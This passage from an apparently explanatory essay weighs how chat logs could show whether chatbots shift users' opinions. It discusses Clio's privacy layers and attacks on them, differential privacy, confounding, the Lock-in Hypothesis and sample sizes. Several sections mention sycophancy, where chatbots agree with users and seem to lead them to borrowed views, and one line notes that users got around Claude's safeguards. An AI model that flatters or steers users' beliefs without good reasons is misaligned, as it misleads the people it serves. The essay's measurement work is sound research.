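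Multiple-choice facets would suit drift better. One could record the user's first stance on "cities should cap rents", another the user's last stance, and a third the stance of the replies, and Clio would count the combinations. Naming the proposition in the question also avoids the ban on proper nouns. Each question needs a "no stated position" option, because Claude will otherwise supply a position. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a facet about users' attitudes to running, where Claude might conclude that someone dislikes running because she asked for book recommendations.

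Even with these questions, the labelling would not be blind, because Claude reads the whole conversation before answering.

### What the 2024 tests covered

Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages and ran Clio on them. It placed 94% under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it placed 84% correctly. Anthropic staff also compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were omissions in summaries of long conversations on several subjects. Drift within a session is most likely to appear in long conversations, so these errors would affect it disproportionately.

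All of these tests concern the subject of a conversation. Anthropic now tells researchers not to cite the results to support facets that judge the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, because the paper did not validate those facets. It did not validate judgments about whether someone changed her mind either. Cluster names may also exaggerate. Clio's prompts slightly favour names that describe harm, and Anthropic says that a chatbot's agreement with a user may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". A cluster of conversations in which people learned something about housing could be given a name that suggests one-sided persuasion.

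Cluster sizes are unreliable too, since two runs on the same data produce different clusters. If "Reconsider views on housing regulation" grew by a fifth between March and April, the growth might only mean that the algorithm grouped the conversations differently. Anthropic recommends multiple-choice questions for estimating how common something is and clusters for seeing what it looks like.

Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate the privacy of data from 5,000 conversations at three stages, using the five-point scale. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, as did about 1.5% of the summaries. None of the final cluster descriptions scored 3 or below. The automatic auditor was right 98% of the time on 1,237 test descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details. So private details rarely survive by accident, but no one in the test tried to extract them.

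These protections apply when Anthropic uses Clio for research. When Anthropic uses it to look for abuse, the company drops the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts. A company that treated manipulative drift as a safety problem could therefore examine cases that its published statistics would leave out.

### Opening the system to outside researchers

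Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) reported on a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies. The researchers wrote the facets, and each group received only cluster descriptions and counts from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. A Stanford laboratory studied how people divide work with Claude, an Oxford laboratory studied how people feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time it saves programmers. None measured stance drift. Anthropic could object to a publication on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy, but otherwise had no say in the findings.

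The pilot showed how hard it is to get a question right without reading the chats. Anthropic's own teams reword their facets many times over several weeks. The outside groups could not do that, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford facet because it suspected the wording was at fault.

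Most corrections for classifier errors need a human-labelled sample, but nobody outside the company may read these conversations. For stance drift, this is a bigger obstacle than the limits on what analysts may publish. METR found a partial substitute. It relied on Claude to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, so it tested Claude's estimates on an earlier study of developers in which the real times were known. A stance study could similarly test its classifier on PUPPET, which includes participants' own belief ratings.

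Before releasing the data, Anthropic's staff read every cluster description. They altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, for instance where a description explained how users got around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic also gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users. The specialists identified no users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since it reveals nothing about any particular person, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

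Counts can also leak information. Suppose a cluster contains 100 conversations about an abortion law, and an analyst publishes a table in which 70% of the users kept their position and 29% moved toward the chatbot's. The analyst leaves out the last category because it is too small, but readers can subtract to find that one person moved away. Anthropic accepts such leaks unless they help to identify someone.

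### Testing the protection with attacks

The risk depends heavily on how an analyst writes the summaries. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this on 3,000 made-up conversations, about 60% of which contained planted traceable strings such as invented email addresses. Mehta sorted the conversations into 54 clusters. When the published summaries quoted examples from the conversations, planted strings appeared in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an email address, a phone number, a postcode or a planted string. No strings leaked, but only 32 clusters remained.

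The result was perfect partly because the deletion rules included patterns for the planted strings. The rules would miss a description such as "a councillor who changed her mind about the stadium". Mehta was also not testing Clio, whose descriptions are not supposed to quote anyone. The finding still applies to drift research, because the most convincing evidence an analyst could print is a quotation from someone explaining what changed her mind.

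In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) successfully attacked a local copy of Clio, which they ran on a mixture of real WildChat conversations and artificial medical ones. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial chats, and was almost always right when claiming to have done so. The share fell as the number of conversations in the analysis grew. The automatic privacy audit missed major leaks. The researchers did not attack Anthropic's live system or use real patients, so 65% is not an estimate of the risk to Claude's users. The attack does show that several layers of protection can fail together, which the argument for using layers assumes is unlikely.

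The attack requires an outsider to get conversations into the data being analyzed. When the researchers reported it, Anthropic questioned how feasible that was, acknowledged the general risk and described improvements it was exploring, including better filtering of sensitive content. In its August appendix, Anthropic calls such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. Anthropic announces the sampling period only after a study ends, and the planted conversations would have to get through random sampling, clustering and review by software and people.

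Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not adequately rule out their attack. Outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, which would give them both the means and a motive that the audit did not consider. Privacy would then depend mainly on how hard it is to insert enough conversations, possibly millions, and Annamalai's group says malicious actors reportedly do this routinely. They think an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than seems likely today. Kairouz works at Google, a competitor, and helped design the alternative to Clio described below, but the attack's success on the local copy doesn't depend on who ran it. The dispute is about how likely a real attack is, and two weeks of work by people who saw only the finished clusters can't settle that.

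### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal, so that nobody has to judge whether a description sounds too specific. Let $x$ be a set of conversations and $x'$ the same set with one conversation added or removed. A program $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of possible results $E$,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

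With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a given conversation in the data as without it. Someone who thought there was an even chance that the conversation was included could be at most 73% sure after seeing the result. Programs enforce this limit by adding random noise. The limit holds whatever the other conversations contain, including any an attacker planted.

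In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a system at Google that gives this guarantee for summaries of chats. Like Clio, Urania uses a model to summarise each conversation, then converts the summaries into embeddings and clusters them, but its clustering algorithm adds noise. Urania also adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster that then falls below a threshold. For each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the count of each keyword. Another model writes the cluster's description from the most frequent keywords alone. Since that model never sees a conversation, it cannot repeat a private detail, even if it ignores its instructions.

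A description written from keywords would be of little use for detecting drift, because "rent, landlords, regulation, opinion" could describe people moving in either direction or not moving at all. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses Urania in a way better suited to drift. It covers 2.1 million conversations in which people had Google's Gemini create or edit images. A model answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked to remove an object, and the paper reports only the percentage of yes answers in each cluster. It excludes clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, and $\varepsilon$ for all the published statistics together is at most 0.04, a very strict limit. For drift, one of the questions could be whether the user's stated position moved toward the chatbot's.

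Urania's guarantee covers each conversation, not each user. If someone discusses rent control in 30 conversations, the limit on what the results reveal about her can loosen from $\varepsilon$ to as much as $30\varepsilon$. The guarantee also covers only what the company publishes. Software still reads and labels every conversation in the sample, so differential privacy does not remove the need for an exception under Article 9.

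### A worked example with $\varepsilon = 1$

Suppose a company wants to publish how many users moved toward the chatbot's position on each topic, with $\varepsilon = 1$ for each user. If each user can add to only one count, removing a user changes one number by 1, and the Laplace noise added to each count has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, or about 1.4. If each user can add to 20 counts, removing a user could change 20 numbers, so the noise has to be 20 times larger, with a standard deviation of about 28.

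With that much noise, a topic with 40 drifting users could easily appear in the table as anything from −20 to 100. One with 4,000 would appear as about 3,940 to 4,060, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose. Small topics also lose much more accuracy relative to ordinary sampling variation. If the users are a sample, a count of 4,000 would already vary by about 63 between samples, so the privacy noise adds little. A count of 40 would vary by only about 6, and the privacy noise is more than four times as large.

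The company can reduce the noise by lowering the limit on topics per user. Few people will change their minds about more than two public issues in a month. With a limit of two, the noise would fall to about 2.8, and a count of 40 would become readable. The limit would affect only the few people who drift on more than two topics, but they may be the most important people to count in a study of influence.

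Repeated publication weakens the protection. Publishing the table every month with $\varepsilon = 1$ would add up to $\varepsilon = 12$ over a year, which gives very little protection. Keeping the yearly total at 1 would require 12 times as much noise each month, with a standard deviation of about 17 with one topic per user and 340 with 20.

### Rare harms disappear first

Minimum cluster sizes and noise both hide small groups, where some of the worst kinds of drift may occur. Suppose a chatbot moves 1,000 users a month toward dangerous medical beliefs. If they all discussed the same treatment, they would form a large, visible cluster, but if they discussed 100 treatments, with ten users each, a minimum size of 25 would remove them all. Anthropic merges some undersized clusters, so these users might instead turn up in something like "Discuss alternative health options", where nothing would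 suggest a problem. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviours, even very harmful ones.

An analyst can recover the total by asking one question about all the conversations, such as whether the user moved toward a claim that contradicts medical consensus. A count of 1,000 is safe to publish, and the noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ would hardly affect it. But readers would not learn which treatments were involved, information that the people best placed to correct the model's answers would need.

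False alarms would far outnumber rare cases of stance drift, so someone would still have to read some conversations to estimate the real number. For an analyst who wants a total, privacy rules for published results are therefore less of an obstacle than they first appear, but the rule against reading conversations is a major one.

### Following people over months

Finding drift across sessions requires linking one person's conversations, which these systems often avoid. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that Clio never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude conversations, reports that privacy restrictions limited it to single transcripts. Anthropic also argues that nobody could identify users by combining several of its studies, because each draws a new random sample.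 It says it would reconsider this if it ever supported research that follows people over time.

Chat logs may also be deleted too soon to study drift. According to Lupa.cz's *Claude nově chce využívat data z chatů k trénování AI*, a Czech news report from 2025, Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user agrees to their use in training and for 30 days otherwise. A year-long study of drift could therefore include only users who had agreed, and they may differ from other users in how much they trust the company.

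Security teams have the same problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped offering immediate deletion for its most capable models because the most sophisticated misuse spreads across many sessions and accounts. Banks and other regulated firms objected to Anthropic holding their data, so it let them keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems still search the logs for signs of misuse, but the alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee reads them.

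A similar arrangement for individuals would put the stance classifier on the user's own phone or computer. The device could compare her statements over months and send the company only a deliberately unreliable answer to a question such as "Did she move toward the chatbot's position on rent control?" With $\varepsilon = 1$, it would send the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. The company can correct for the known error rate, but the total is much less precise because every device adds its own noise. With a million users, the total would have a standard deviation of about 960, so a topic with 4,000 drifting users would still stand out but one with 40 would not. Most chatbot companies store the conversations on their servers anyway, so this method would keep them from building a database of opinions but wouldn't keep the chats private. The classifier would also have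 to be small enough to run on a phone, and smaller models make more labelling errors.

A consenting panel, like the one suggested earlier for calibrating the classifier, would solve more of the problems. Members can give explicit consent under Article 9, allow the company to link their conversations, and let a person read some of them to check the labels. Anthropic already has part of such an arrangement. The terms of Anthropic Interviewer, its tool for interviewing users, allow the company to combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude usage, and to compare the answers of people who take part more than once. But as with calibration, members would be unrepresentative and would know they were being studied.

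Secure computation would let a study include everyone whose logs the company may lawfully use. The conversations stay on protected servers, for example inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor whose contents even the server's operator cannot read. Analysts submit questions and receive only noisy totals. An independent auditor has to check the questions together, because two that are harmless separately can expose someone when combined. If 512 users moved toward the chatbot's position on an abortion law, and the count is 511 when the analyst leaves out one small village, then one person in that village did so. The system would therefore record every question and stop answering when the total $\varepsilon$ reached a limit.

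This design suits average drift particularly well. Each user's directional drift on the five-point scale lies between −4 and +4, so adding or removing one person changes the sum of the scores by at most 4. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise on the sum has a standard deviation of about 5.7. For 10,000 users, this noise shifts the average by less than a thousandth of a step, while ordinary labelling errors shift it by about a hundredth. A company could link each person's conversations inside the enclave and publish the average drift over a year while revealing almost nothing about anyone. It would still need to keep the logs for that year, and an outside auditor would have to confirm that the enclave was running the software the company described.

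## Telling the chatbot's influence from other causes of change

Suppose a company finds that 10,000 users ended the year an average of 0.2 steps closer to the chatbot's position than they started it. The figure may be precise, but it doesn't show that the chatbot changed anyone's position. The log contains only people who chose to talk to the chatbot, so there is no control group to show how views would have changed without it.

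*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports that researchers treat a change of attitude as strong evidence of persuasion, whether they compare groups or the same people before and after. That is reasonable when the groups are randomly assigned. Conversation logs provide only before-and-after readings, which are much weaker evidence on their own.

### Regression to the mean

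Part of the gap between users and a chatbot will close through regression to the mean, a purely statistical effect. A stance label reflects a user's opinion, but also noise from their mood, their wording and the classifier's mistakes. If a user's first message is labeled extreme, some of this noise probably pushed it that way, and the noise will probably not push the next message as far.

To see how large it is, split each reading into belief and error as before, $s_t = b + e_t$, with errors unrelated to $b$ and to one another. If nobody changes their mind, the correlation between the two readings is

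$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(b)}{\operatorname{Var}(b) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

This is the share of the spread in readings that comes from real differences between people. The best straight-line prediction of the second reading keeps only that share of the user's distance from the average stance $\mu$:

$$E[s_1 \mid s_0] = \mu + \rho\,(s_0 - \mu)$$

If two measurements of the same users' stances have a correlation of 0.7, a user first measured 2 points from the average is expected to be 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points from it the second time. If the chatbot's stance is also at the average, her distance from it would appear to shrink by 0.6 points, or 30%. The percentage is the same at any starting distance, so a population in which nobody changed their mind would appear to have moved 30% of the way to the chatbot's stance.

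The false drift is largest when the model's position is near the average, as chatbots' positions often are. If the model is one point below the average and the user is two points above it, she still moves 0.6 points toward the model, but that is only 20% of the 3-point gap between them. If the model's position is more extreme than nearly everyone's, almost all users are on the same side of it, and their random movements toward and away from it cancel out.

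It also depends on the quality of the readings. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10, and asked again later in the same sitting. Among the 164 who didn't talk to a chatbot in between, the two answers correlated at 0.94. Each extra point in the first answer went with 1.02 points in the second, so there was no regression to the mean. The formula above assumes the readings are equally spread out both times, but here the second answers were slightly more spread out. A classifier's labels for chat messages written months apart will be far noisier than two survey answers given minutes apart.

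Choosing people for their strong views makes it harder to tell persuasion from regression to the mean, and a control group helps only if the researchers chose it in the same way. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot tried to make 47 participants more lenient, and their moral ratings all started above the midpoint of 5. Both persuasion and regression to the mean would lower such ratings. Ratings in the control condition stayed flat, at 5.40 before and after and 5.37 at follow-up, but they started close to the midpoint, where there may have been little regression. The researchers also ran separate analyses that they say excluded regression to the mean, and those are better evidence than the flat control ratings.

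### Causes outside the conversation

People tend to ask about a subject when something has made them think about it. For example, a woman who has supported rent control for years inherits a flat, starts letting it out, and asks a chatbot for the case against rent control. She ends the session opposed to it, but her view had begun to change before she asked. Her question also reflects her new view, so a sycophantic chatbot will agree with it, and the chatbot will appear to have led her to a view it took from her.

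News that comes out between sessions can change both the user's stance and the chatbot's. Suppose a user supports rent control in March, and in May a newspaper reports that a nearby city has repealed its cap because flats were disappearing from the market. In June the user opposes rent control, and the chatbot, which can search the web, now cites the same report. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), a paper on how traits seem to spread between friends, calls this environmental confounding. Two connected people tend to be exposed to the same things, which can change them both.

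Users may also choose a chatbot that shares their views, much as similar people tend to form ties in social networks, a tendency called homophily. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured. The injuries also change their weight, so it looks as if one friend's weight affects the other's. In the same way, a man whose politics are moving to the right might switch to a chatbot with more conservative answers and then keep moving right. Choosing a like-minded chatbot explains why the user's and the chatbot's stances were close at the start, but it explains a narrowing gap only if whatever led to the choice is also changing the user's opinions.

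Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that similarity, influence and the effects of people's own traits produce the same patterns in network data. Telling them apart requires strong assumptions about how influence works or about having measured the right traits. Shalizi and Thomas also use simple examples to show that an asymmetry between two parties can't identify a causal effect, so an analyst can't conclude that influence runs mainly from chatbot to user because users' later stances track the chatbot's earlier ones more closely than the reverse.

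Chat logs have one advantage over friendship networks, which is that researchers can ask the chatbot a neutral question to find its stance without any user's influence. They can't isolate a person's stance this way, so the problem remains for the user.

### Substitutes for a control group

An analyst can compare chats in which the model took a side with placebo chats, in which it discussed the same proposition without taking one. The analyst measures how far users in each group moved toward the position the model gives when asked neutrally, then subtracts the placebo group's movement from the other group's. If users moved 0.45 steps when the model took that side and 0.30 when it took none, the estimated influence is 0.15 steps.

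Comparing conversations in which the model took a side with those in which it didn't assumes that users in both groups would have moved equally if the model had never taken a side. This is doubtful because models don't take sides at random. They may do so more often when the evidence is clear or when a user presses them, and users who press may be more willing to change their views. Matching the groups on starting stance, date and wording helps with the differences that the log records.

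Placebo chats must also leave people's stances unchanged. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,523 people in the United States in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. Those who talked to a model told to present both sides gave nearly the same answers as those who had no conversation (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no difference, with a 90% interval from 0.84 to 1.27). But a model with no instruction to take a side may still lean, as GPT-4o did in the experiment by Frantzi and colleagues. Placebo chats should therefore be ones with balanced replies, whatever the model's instructions.

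User fixed effects compare each person with herself. The analyst fits

$$s_{it} = \alpha_i + \tau_t + \beta\,m_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $s_{it}$ is user $i$'s stance in month $t$ and $m_{it}$ is the stance of the answers she had read before then. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs everything about her that stays the same, such as her age or long-standing politics, and $\tau_t$ absorbs news that affected everyone equally that month. The estimate $\beta$ is how far her stance moves, relative to her own average, for each step that the answers move. This deals with people who choose a like-minded chatbot because of fixed traits. It doesn't deal with the woman who inherited a flat, since her circumstances changed. The model's answers must also not depend on what she said earlier, an assumption that sycophancy and chatbot memory both break. And the method learns only from users who received differently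 slanted answers on the same proposition at different times, who are probably few.

Timing can help when a user states her position several times. If the model changed her mind, her stance should be steady before the model's statement and shift after it. If her stance was already shifting in the same direction in the previous few messages, the statement probably mattered less. This assumes that nothing else influenced her at the same moment. Slow causes, such as a gradual change in her politics, are unlikely to coincide with one reply, but a cause that also prompted her question will. If a user writes "I've just read that landlords are selling up, is that the cap?", her stance may change right after the answer because of the article. Most sessions are also too short to show a steady period beforehand.

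### Model updates and chance

When a company replaces its model overnight, users just before and just after the switch should be much alike, but the answers they get may differ. An abrupt change in users' stances at that date is therefore evidence that the chatbot influenced them. The analyst has to assume that nothing else changed on the same day, including who used the chatbot and what they asked. This assumption is least plausible for a widely advertised new model, which attracts newcomers and, as Zhu and colleagues found, leads existing users to experiment with their wording again, so a quiet update is better for this purpose.

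The update must also change the stance of the answers. Aldahoul and colleagues found 1,019 political conversations in a large set of real ChatGPT logs and had three language models judge the lean of the replies. For the first version of GPT-3.5, from March 2023, the judges classed 16.8% of replies as liberal and 8.2% as conservative, a net liberal lean of 8.6 points. For the June version, they classed 86.7% as neutral and only 1.9% as conservative, which leaves about 11% liberal and a net lean of about 9.5 points. An analyst who looked only at the average lean would have seen little change and missed the large fall in the share of conservative replies. These differences are uncertain, because different people put different questions to each version and the judges agreed only modestly.

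Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so two people who send the same question can get answers that lean differently. This randomness allows something closer to an experiment. An analyst can send each user's exact opening question to the same model version, say, 50 times and average the lean of the answers. The difference between that average and the lean of the answer the user received is due to chance. If users whose answers leaned further against rent control than the average for their question later moved further against it, their own traits can't explain why.

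The method assumes that the analyst has reproduced everything that shaped the original answer, including hidden instructions, stored memories and any web pages the model retrieved. Chatbot companies can do this far more easily than outsiders. The analyst can use only the first answer, because later ones depend on how the user responded. People who get a surprising answer may be more likely to reply, so the analyst must also check whether chance differences in the answers affected who stated a second position.

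### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used model updates to look for chatbot influence in WildChat. They are concerned about a feedback loop in which companies train models on what people write, the models repeat popular beliefs to users, users take this as independent confirmation, and the next model learns the strengthened beliefs. Users as a group would eventually settle on views that new evidence could hardly change, which they call lock-in.

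The paper first models $N-1$ users and one chatbot who all estimate the same quantity. The chatbot gives each user's belief a weight $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the chatbot's belief a weight $\lambda_2$. If $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ exceeds 1, the group is certain to converge on a wrong value, because everyone keeps recounting the same evidence. With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to be just above 0.1. In a later simulation, 100 people played by a small OpenAI model repeatedly consulted a simulated authority that could see everyone's beliefs. Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale. Only the WildChat analysis involved real people.

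The study by Qiu and colleagues began with 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that shared their first 75 characters with more than 75 others, since most of these came from people using the site as a free service for their own software. They then used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts, such as "environmental protection", and arranged them in a tree with specific concepts at the tips and broad groups near the root. Another model picked out the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. The paper calls these concepts value-laden, and its main results concern them.

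Their main measure, lineage diversity, asks how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log E\left[\,|T| / |T_{l(u,v)}|\,\right]}{\log |T|}$$

Here $|T|$ is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and $|T_{l(u,v)}|$ is the number in the smallest branch that contains both $u$ and $v$. If every pair meets only at the root, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and diversity is 1. If all the concepts are identical, diversity is 0. In a tree of a million concepts where every pair meets in a branch of a thousand, the ratio is 1,000 and diversity is 0.5.

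Qiu and colleagues tested whether diversity fell over time and whether its trend turned downward when the site switched to a new model version. In the first test, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell significantly among GPT-4 conversations but rose significantly among GPT-3.5 conversations.

For the second test they used a regression kink design, which checks whether the slope of a trend changes abruptly at a known date. They reason that other causes nearly always change smoothly, so a sudden bend points to the event on that date. They used the dates when WildChat's own site switched versions, which were usually later than OpenAI's releases. They also argue that new models from rival companies didn't coincide with these dates. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches that had enough data.

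The per-user regression covered only the most active 1% of users. It tested whether a person's diversity was lower after more version switches, controlling for date, language, message length and other factors. For this regression and both GPT-3.5 switches, the table gives the direction of the estimated effect on diversity and its p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.

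| Measure of diversity | Switch to June 2023 version | Switch to January 2024 version | Per-user regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage, value-laden concepts | Down, < 0.05 | Down, < 0.05 | Down, 0.07 |
| Lineage, all conversations | Down, < 0.05 | Down, < 0.05 | Down, 0.50 |
| Lineage, templated messages removed | Down, < 0.05 | Down, 0.15 | Down, 0.35 |
| Depth in the tree, value-laden | Down, < 0.05 | Down, 0.41 | Down, 0.98 |
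| Spread across topics, value-laden | Down, < 0.05 | Up, 0.06 | Down, < 0.05 |
| Overlap between conversations, value-laden | Down, < 0.05 | Down, 0.63 | Down, < 0.05 |

The results for the June switch look the same on every measure. The change at the January switch is significant on two of the six measures, and on one measure it is in the opposite direction. In the per-user regression, all six estimates are negative, but only two are significant, and the main measure isn't one of them. The six measures describe the same conversations, so their agreement in direction is much weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be. Qiu and colleagues describe the per-user results as moderate support.

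The researchers call their results early-stage evidence. They say they aren't yet certain why diversity dropped, that they could not remove every confounder, and that kink designs based on time are vulnerable to other events that happen around the same time. They recommend randomized trials, run either by AI companies or by outsiders using a browser extension that alters chatbot answers.

The per-user regression is a mixed model, which assumes that differences between users are random and unrelated to when they used the site. That assumption is doubtful in a year-long log of a free website, and fixed effects would not need it. The regression also assumes a straight-line trend over time, so any bend in the real trend could show up as an effect of the switches. One could check the kinks by repeating the test on dates when no version changed. If many of those dates also show significant kinks,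 the kinks at the three switches are weak evidence that the version changes had an effect.

### Why fewer concepts do not mean more agreement

Even if the new versions did reduce diversity, that would not be stance drift, because a concept such as "rent control" doesn't show whether the user is for or against it. Suppose 100 people write about rent control in March, half of them in favour, and in June all 100 oppose it because the chatbot opposed it. The concepts are the same, so lineage diversity hasn't changed. If users instead stopped asking about religion in June and wrote only about housing, diversity would fall without anyone changing their mind. A new version might cause this by refusing certain questions or by being more useful for certain tasks.

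The analysis also never measures the chatbot's stance, so it can't show whether users moved toward that stance. In the simulations, diversity meant the range of positions on one question, which narrowed as the simulated people converged, but in WildChat it means the range of subjects people wrote about. The paper treats falling diversity as an early sign of lock-in, but the simulations support this only for diversity of positions.

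The same design would work better with stances. An analyst could ask the old and new versions the same neutral questions and choose propositions on which their answers differ. If the new version is more favourable to rent control and less favourable to congestion charges, the trend in users' stances should shift upward on rent control and downward on congestion charges at the switch date. A general change in who uses the site would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

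### How large an effect to expect

Two experiments are a better guide to ordinary use than most, because some of their participants talked to models that had not been told to argue for anything.

In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, participants considered policy proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, a program randomly assigned them to a model that leaned conservative or liberal on that topic, a balanced model, or no conversation. Some leaning models had instructions to argue their side, and others had to stay on topic and otherwise behave naturally. After a three-minute chat, participants chose "support" or "oppose".

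Models told to argue a side moved people toward it by 10.6 percentage points more than the natural models did. The natural models had no detectable effect (−0.2 points; odds ratio 0.98, 95% interval 0.82 to 1.17). The interval excludes the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful, an odds ratio of about 1.56. Judging by how the paper's other odds ratios convert to percentage points, that threshold would be about 4 points, and the top of the interval is about 1.4. A real effect of one point is therefore still possible, and it would amount to many people if it applied to hundreds of millions of users.

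Frantzi and colleagues did find an effect when participants talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. Some spoke to a version with no assigned stance, and others to versions told to maintain that feminism had gone too far or not far enough, but not instructed to persuade. Compared with a control group that recorded a short statement of their own views, the version with no stance moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough" on the scale from 0 to 10. The "not far enough" version moved them 0.96 points in the same direction, and the "too far" version moved them 0.38 points toward "too far".

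The control group's average answer moved 0.22 points toward "not far enough" without any chatbot, while the group that talked to the version with no stance moved 0.54. An analyst with only the logs would see the 0.54 and attribute all of it to the chatbot, although the control group moved about 40% as far without one. For the version that argued "too far", the analyst would underestimate the chatbot's effect. Its users moved only 0.18 points in that direction, less than half the effect measured against the control group.

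The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A shift of a third of a point on an 11-point scale will rarely turn "support" into "oppose", and Frantzi and colleagues used one topic, one model and longer conversations. GPT-4o has since been retired, and people talking to a cheerful voice about feminism may feel pressure to sound progressive. It is therefore reasonable to expect one ordinary conversation to have an effect of between zero and a few tenths of a point on an 11-point scale. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that small shifts could add up over repeated use or fade between conversations, and neither study followed people for long enough to tell.

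### How many users a study needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{\delta^2}$$

people in each group, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of individual change. In the experiment by Frantzi and colleagues these were 0.92 in the control group and 1.49 in the group that talked to the version with no stance. To detect an effect of 0.37, the formula gives about 176 people per group, close to the 164 they had.

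A log study would need more users, because its measurements of stance are less precise. On the five-point scale from −2 to +2, an effect of 0.37 becomes about 0.15 steps, and the standard deviations become 0.37 and 0.60. Adding a labelling error with a standard deviation of one step to each person's change raises the requirement to about 900 users per group, or 1,800 in total. Each of them must have stated a position on the same proposition twice. If one in twenty people who state a position once does so again, the logs must contain 36,000 people who stated one at least once. Aldahoul and colleagues found 1,019 political conversations of any kind in their ChatGPT logs.

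If the effect is half as large, the study needs four times as many users. Detecting a difference of one percentage point in support for a policy, when support is near 50%, takes about 39,000 users per group. The lucky-answer design also needs many users, because chance differences in slant are small. If the slant of answers varies by chance with a standard deviation of a quarter of a step, and users move 0.15 steps for each step of slant, the study needs about 7,600 users who stated a second position.

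A large company could reach these numbers, but more users don't help if the groups differ at the start. Suppose the model's position is at the average, readings correlate at 0.7, and the chatbot has no influence. If the placebo group starts one step from the average and the other group starts one and a half steps away, regression to the mean moves the first group 0.30 steps and the second 0.45. The difference is 0.15 steps, the same size as the effect the study was designed to find.

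## Telling persuasion from learning

Even good evidence that a chatbot turned a user against rent control isn't by itself a reason to worry. People consult chatbots to find things out, and a good source of information will sometimes change their minds. In the chat logs that *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines, seeking information, writing and processing documents make up 89.5% of users' political turns.

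Getting from drift to harm takes three claims:

1. The user moved because of the model.
2. The reasons the model gave didn't justify the move.
3. An unjustified move harms the user even if she is content with it.

Causal designs test whether the model changed a user's stance, but even a randomised experiment doesn't show which part of the conversation changed it. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment identifies the effect of being put in a condition but not, without further assumptions, the effect of what the two sides then said. Its example is a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are both assigned to the "incivil" condition of an experiment and will presumably have very different conversations.

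The rent-control user might have changed her mind because the model cited good studies, because it flattered her, or because typing out her view made her notice a gap in it. A comparison with a control group would include all three in the chatbot's measured effect. The gap in her argument gives her a reason to think differently about housing, even though the model didn't supply it, while flattery gives her none.

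### Learning, persuasion and manipulation

A person learns when real evidence or sound argument changes her beliefs by about as much as it should. Nobody has to be trying to convince her, and she could learn the same thing from a table of housing statistics.

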